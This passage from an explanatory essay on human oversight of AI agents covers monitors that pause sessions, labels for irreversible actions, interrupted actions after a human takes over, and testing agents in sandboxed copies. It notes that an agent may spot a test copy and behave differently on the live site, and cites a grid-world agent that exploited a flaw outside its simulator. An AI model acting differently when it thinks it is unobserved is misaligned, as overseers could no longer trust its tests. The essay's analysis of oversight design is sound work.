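Outsiders could see the GitHub post, but they couldn't check the grounds for the return. OpenAI didn't report the number of replays, the detection rate or any threshold that the safeguards had to reach, and it named no outside reviewer. Other developers can use the statement to identify steps to consider, but not to judge how well those steps worked.

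The new monitor also creates smaller handbacks during ordinary use. When it pauses a session, the user examines the recorded actions and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This user has much more information than an approver who sees only a green light. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it hasn't published how often the alarms were false.

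### Actions that nobody can undo

None of these systems computes a recoverable region. SOTER's decision module can compute every position a drone could reach in the next second, because physics limits how far it can fly. But an agent with access to email and a company's accounts can send a confidential file to anybody in a single step. A decision module that had to allow for every action such an agent could take would never return control to it.

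Mozannar and colleagues use a rough estimate of whether an action can be reversed. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file needs the user's approval, scrolling doesn't, and a language model decides whether uncertain cases, such as clicking a button, need it. But whether somebody can reverse an action also depends on the state of the system. For example, deleting a file does much less harm if there is a recent backup.

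*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* argues that users can undo an operation only if its designers arranged to keep whatever is needed to reverse it. A software agent's recoverable region therefore has to come largely from its permissions. If the agent works inside a copy of the shop with no internet access, every state is recoverable because the owner can delete the copy. Once the agent can email customers, some states are no longer recoverable.

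Actions that began before the takeover can also cause problems. If the agent had already started publishing the shop's site, the old version might go live while the owner was editing the file. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) raises the design questions of whether an interrupted agent should abort such an action at once or finish the current step, and how to roll back safely after a takeover. A return check needs to cover unfinished actions as well as changed files.

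A trial in a copy also assumes that the agent will act the same way when its actions have real effects. One of the agents in Langlois and Everitt's grid worlds did its task properly in a simulator but exploited a flaw outside it. A language model might recognise a copy of the shop from its test accounts or lack of customers, and then behave differently on the live site. OpenAI continued to monitor its model after restoring access because it accepts that test conditions never perfectly match actual use.

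Monitoring can limit the harm from a bad edit, but it can't undo a sent email or a payment. OpenAI's cloud browser is designed to ask for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse, and the shop's agent could do the same before it publishes the site. The owner would also need to see the changes at that point, because an owner asked only "Publish the site?" wouldn't know that the threshold is back at 100.
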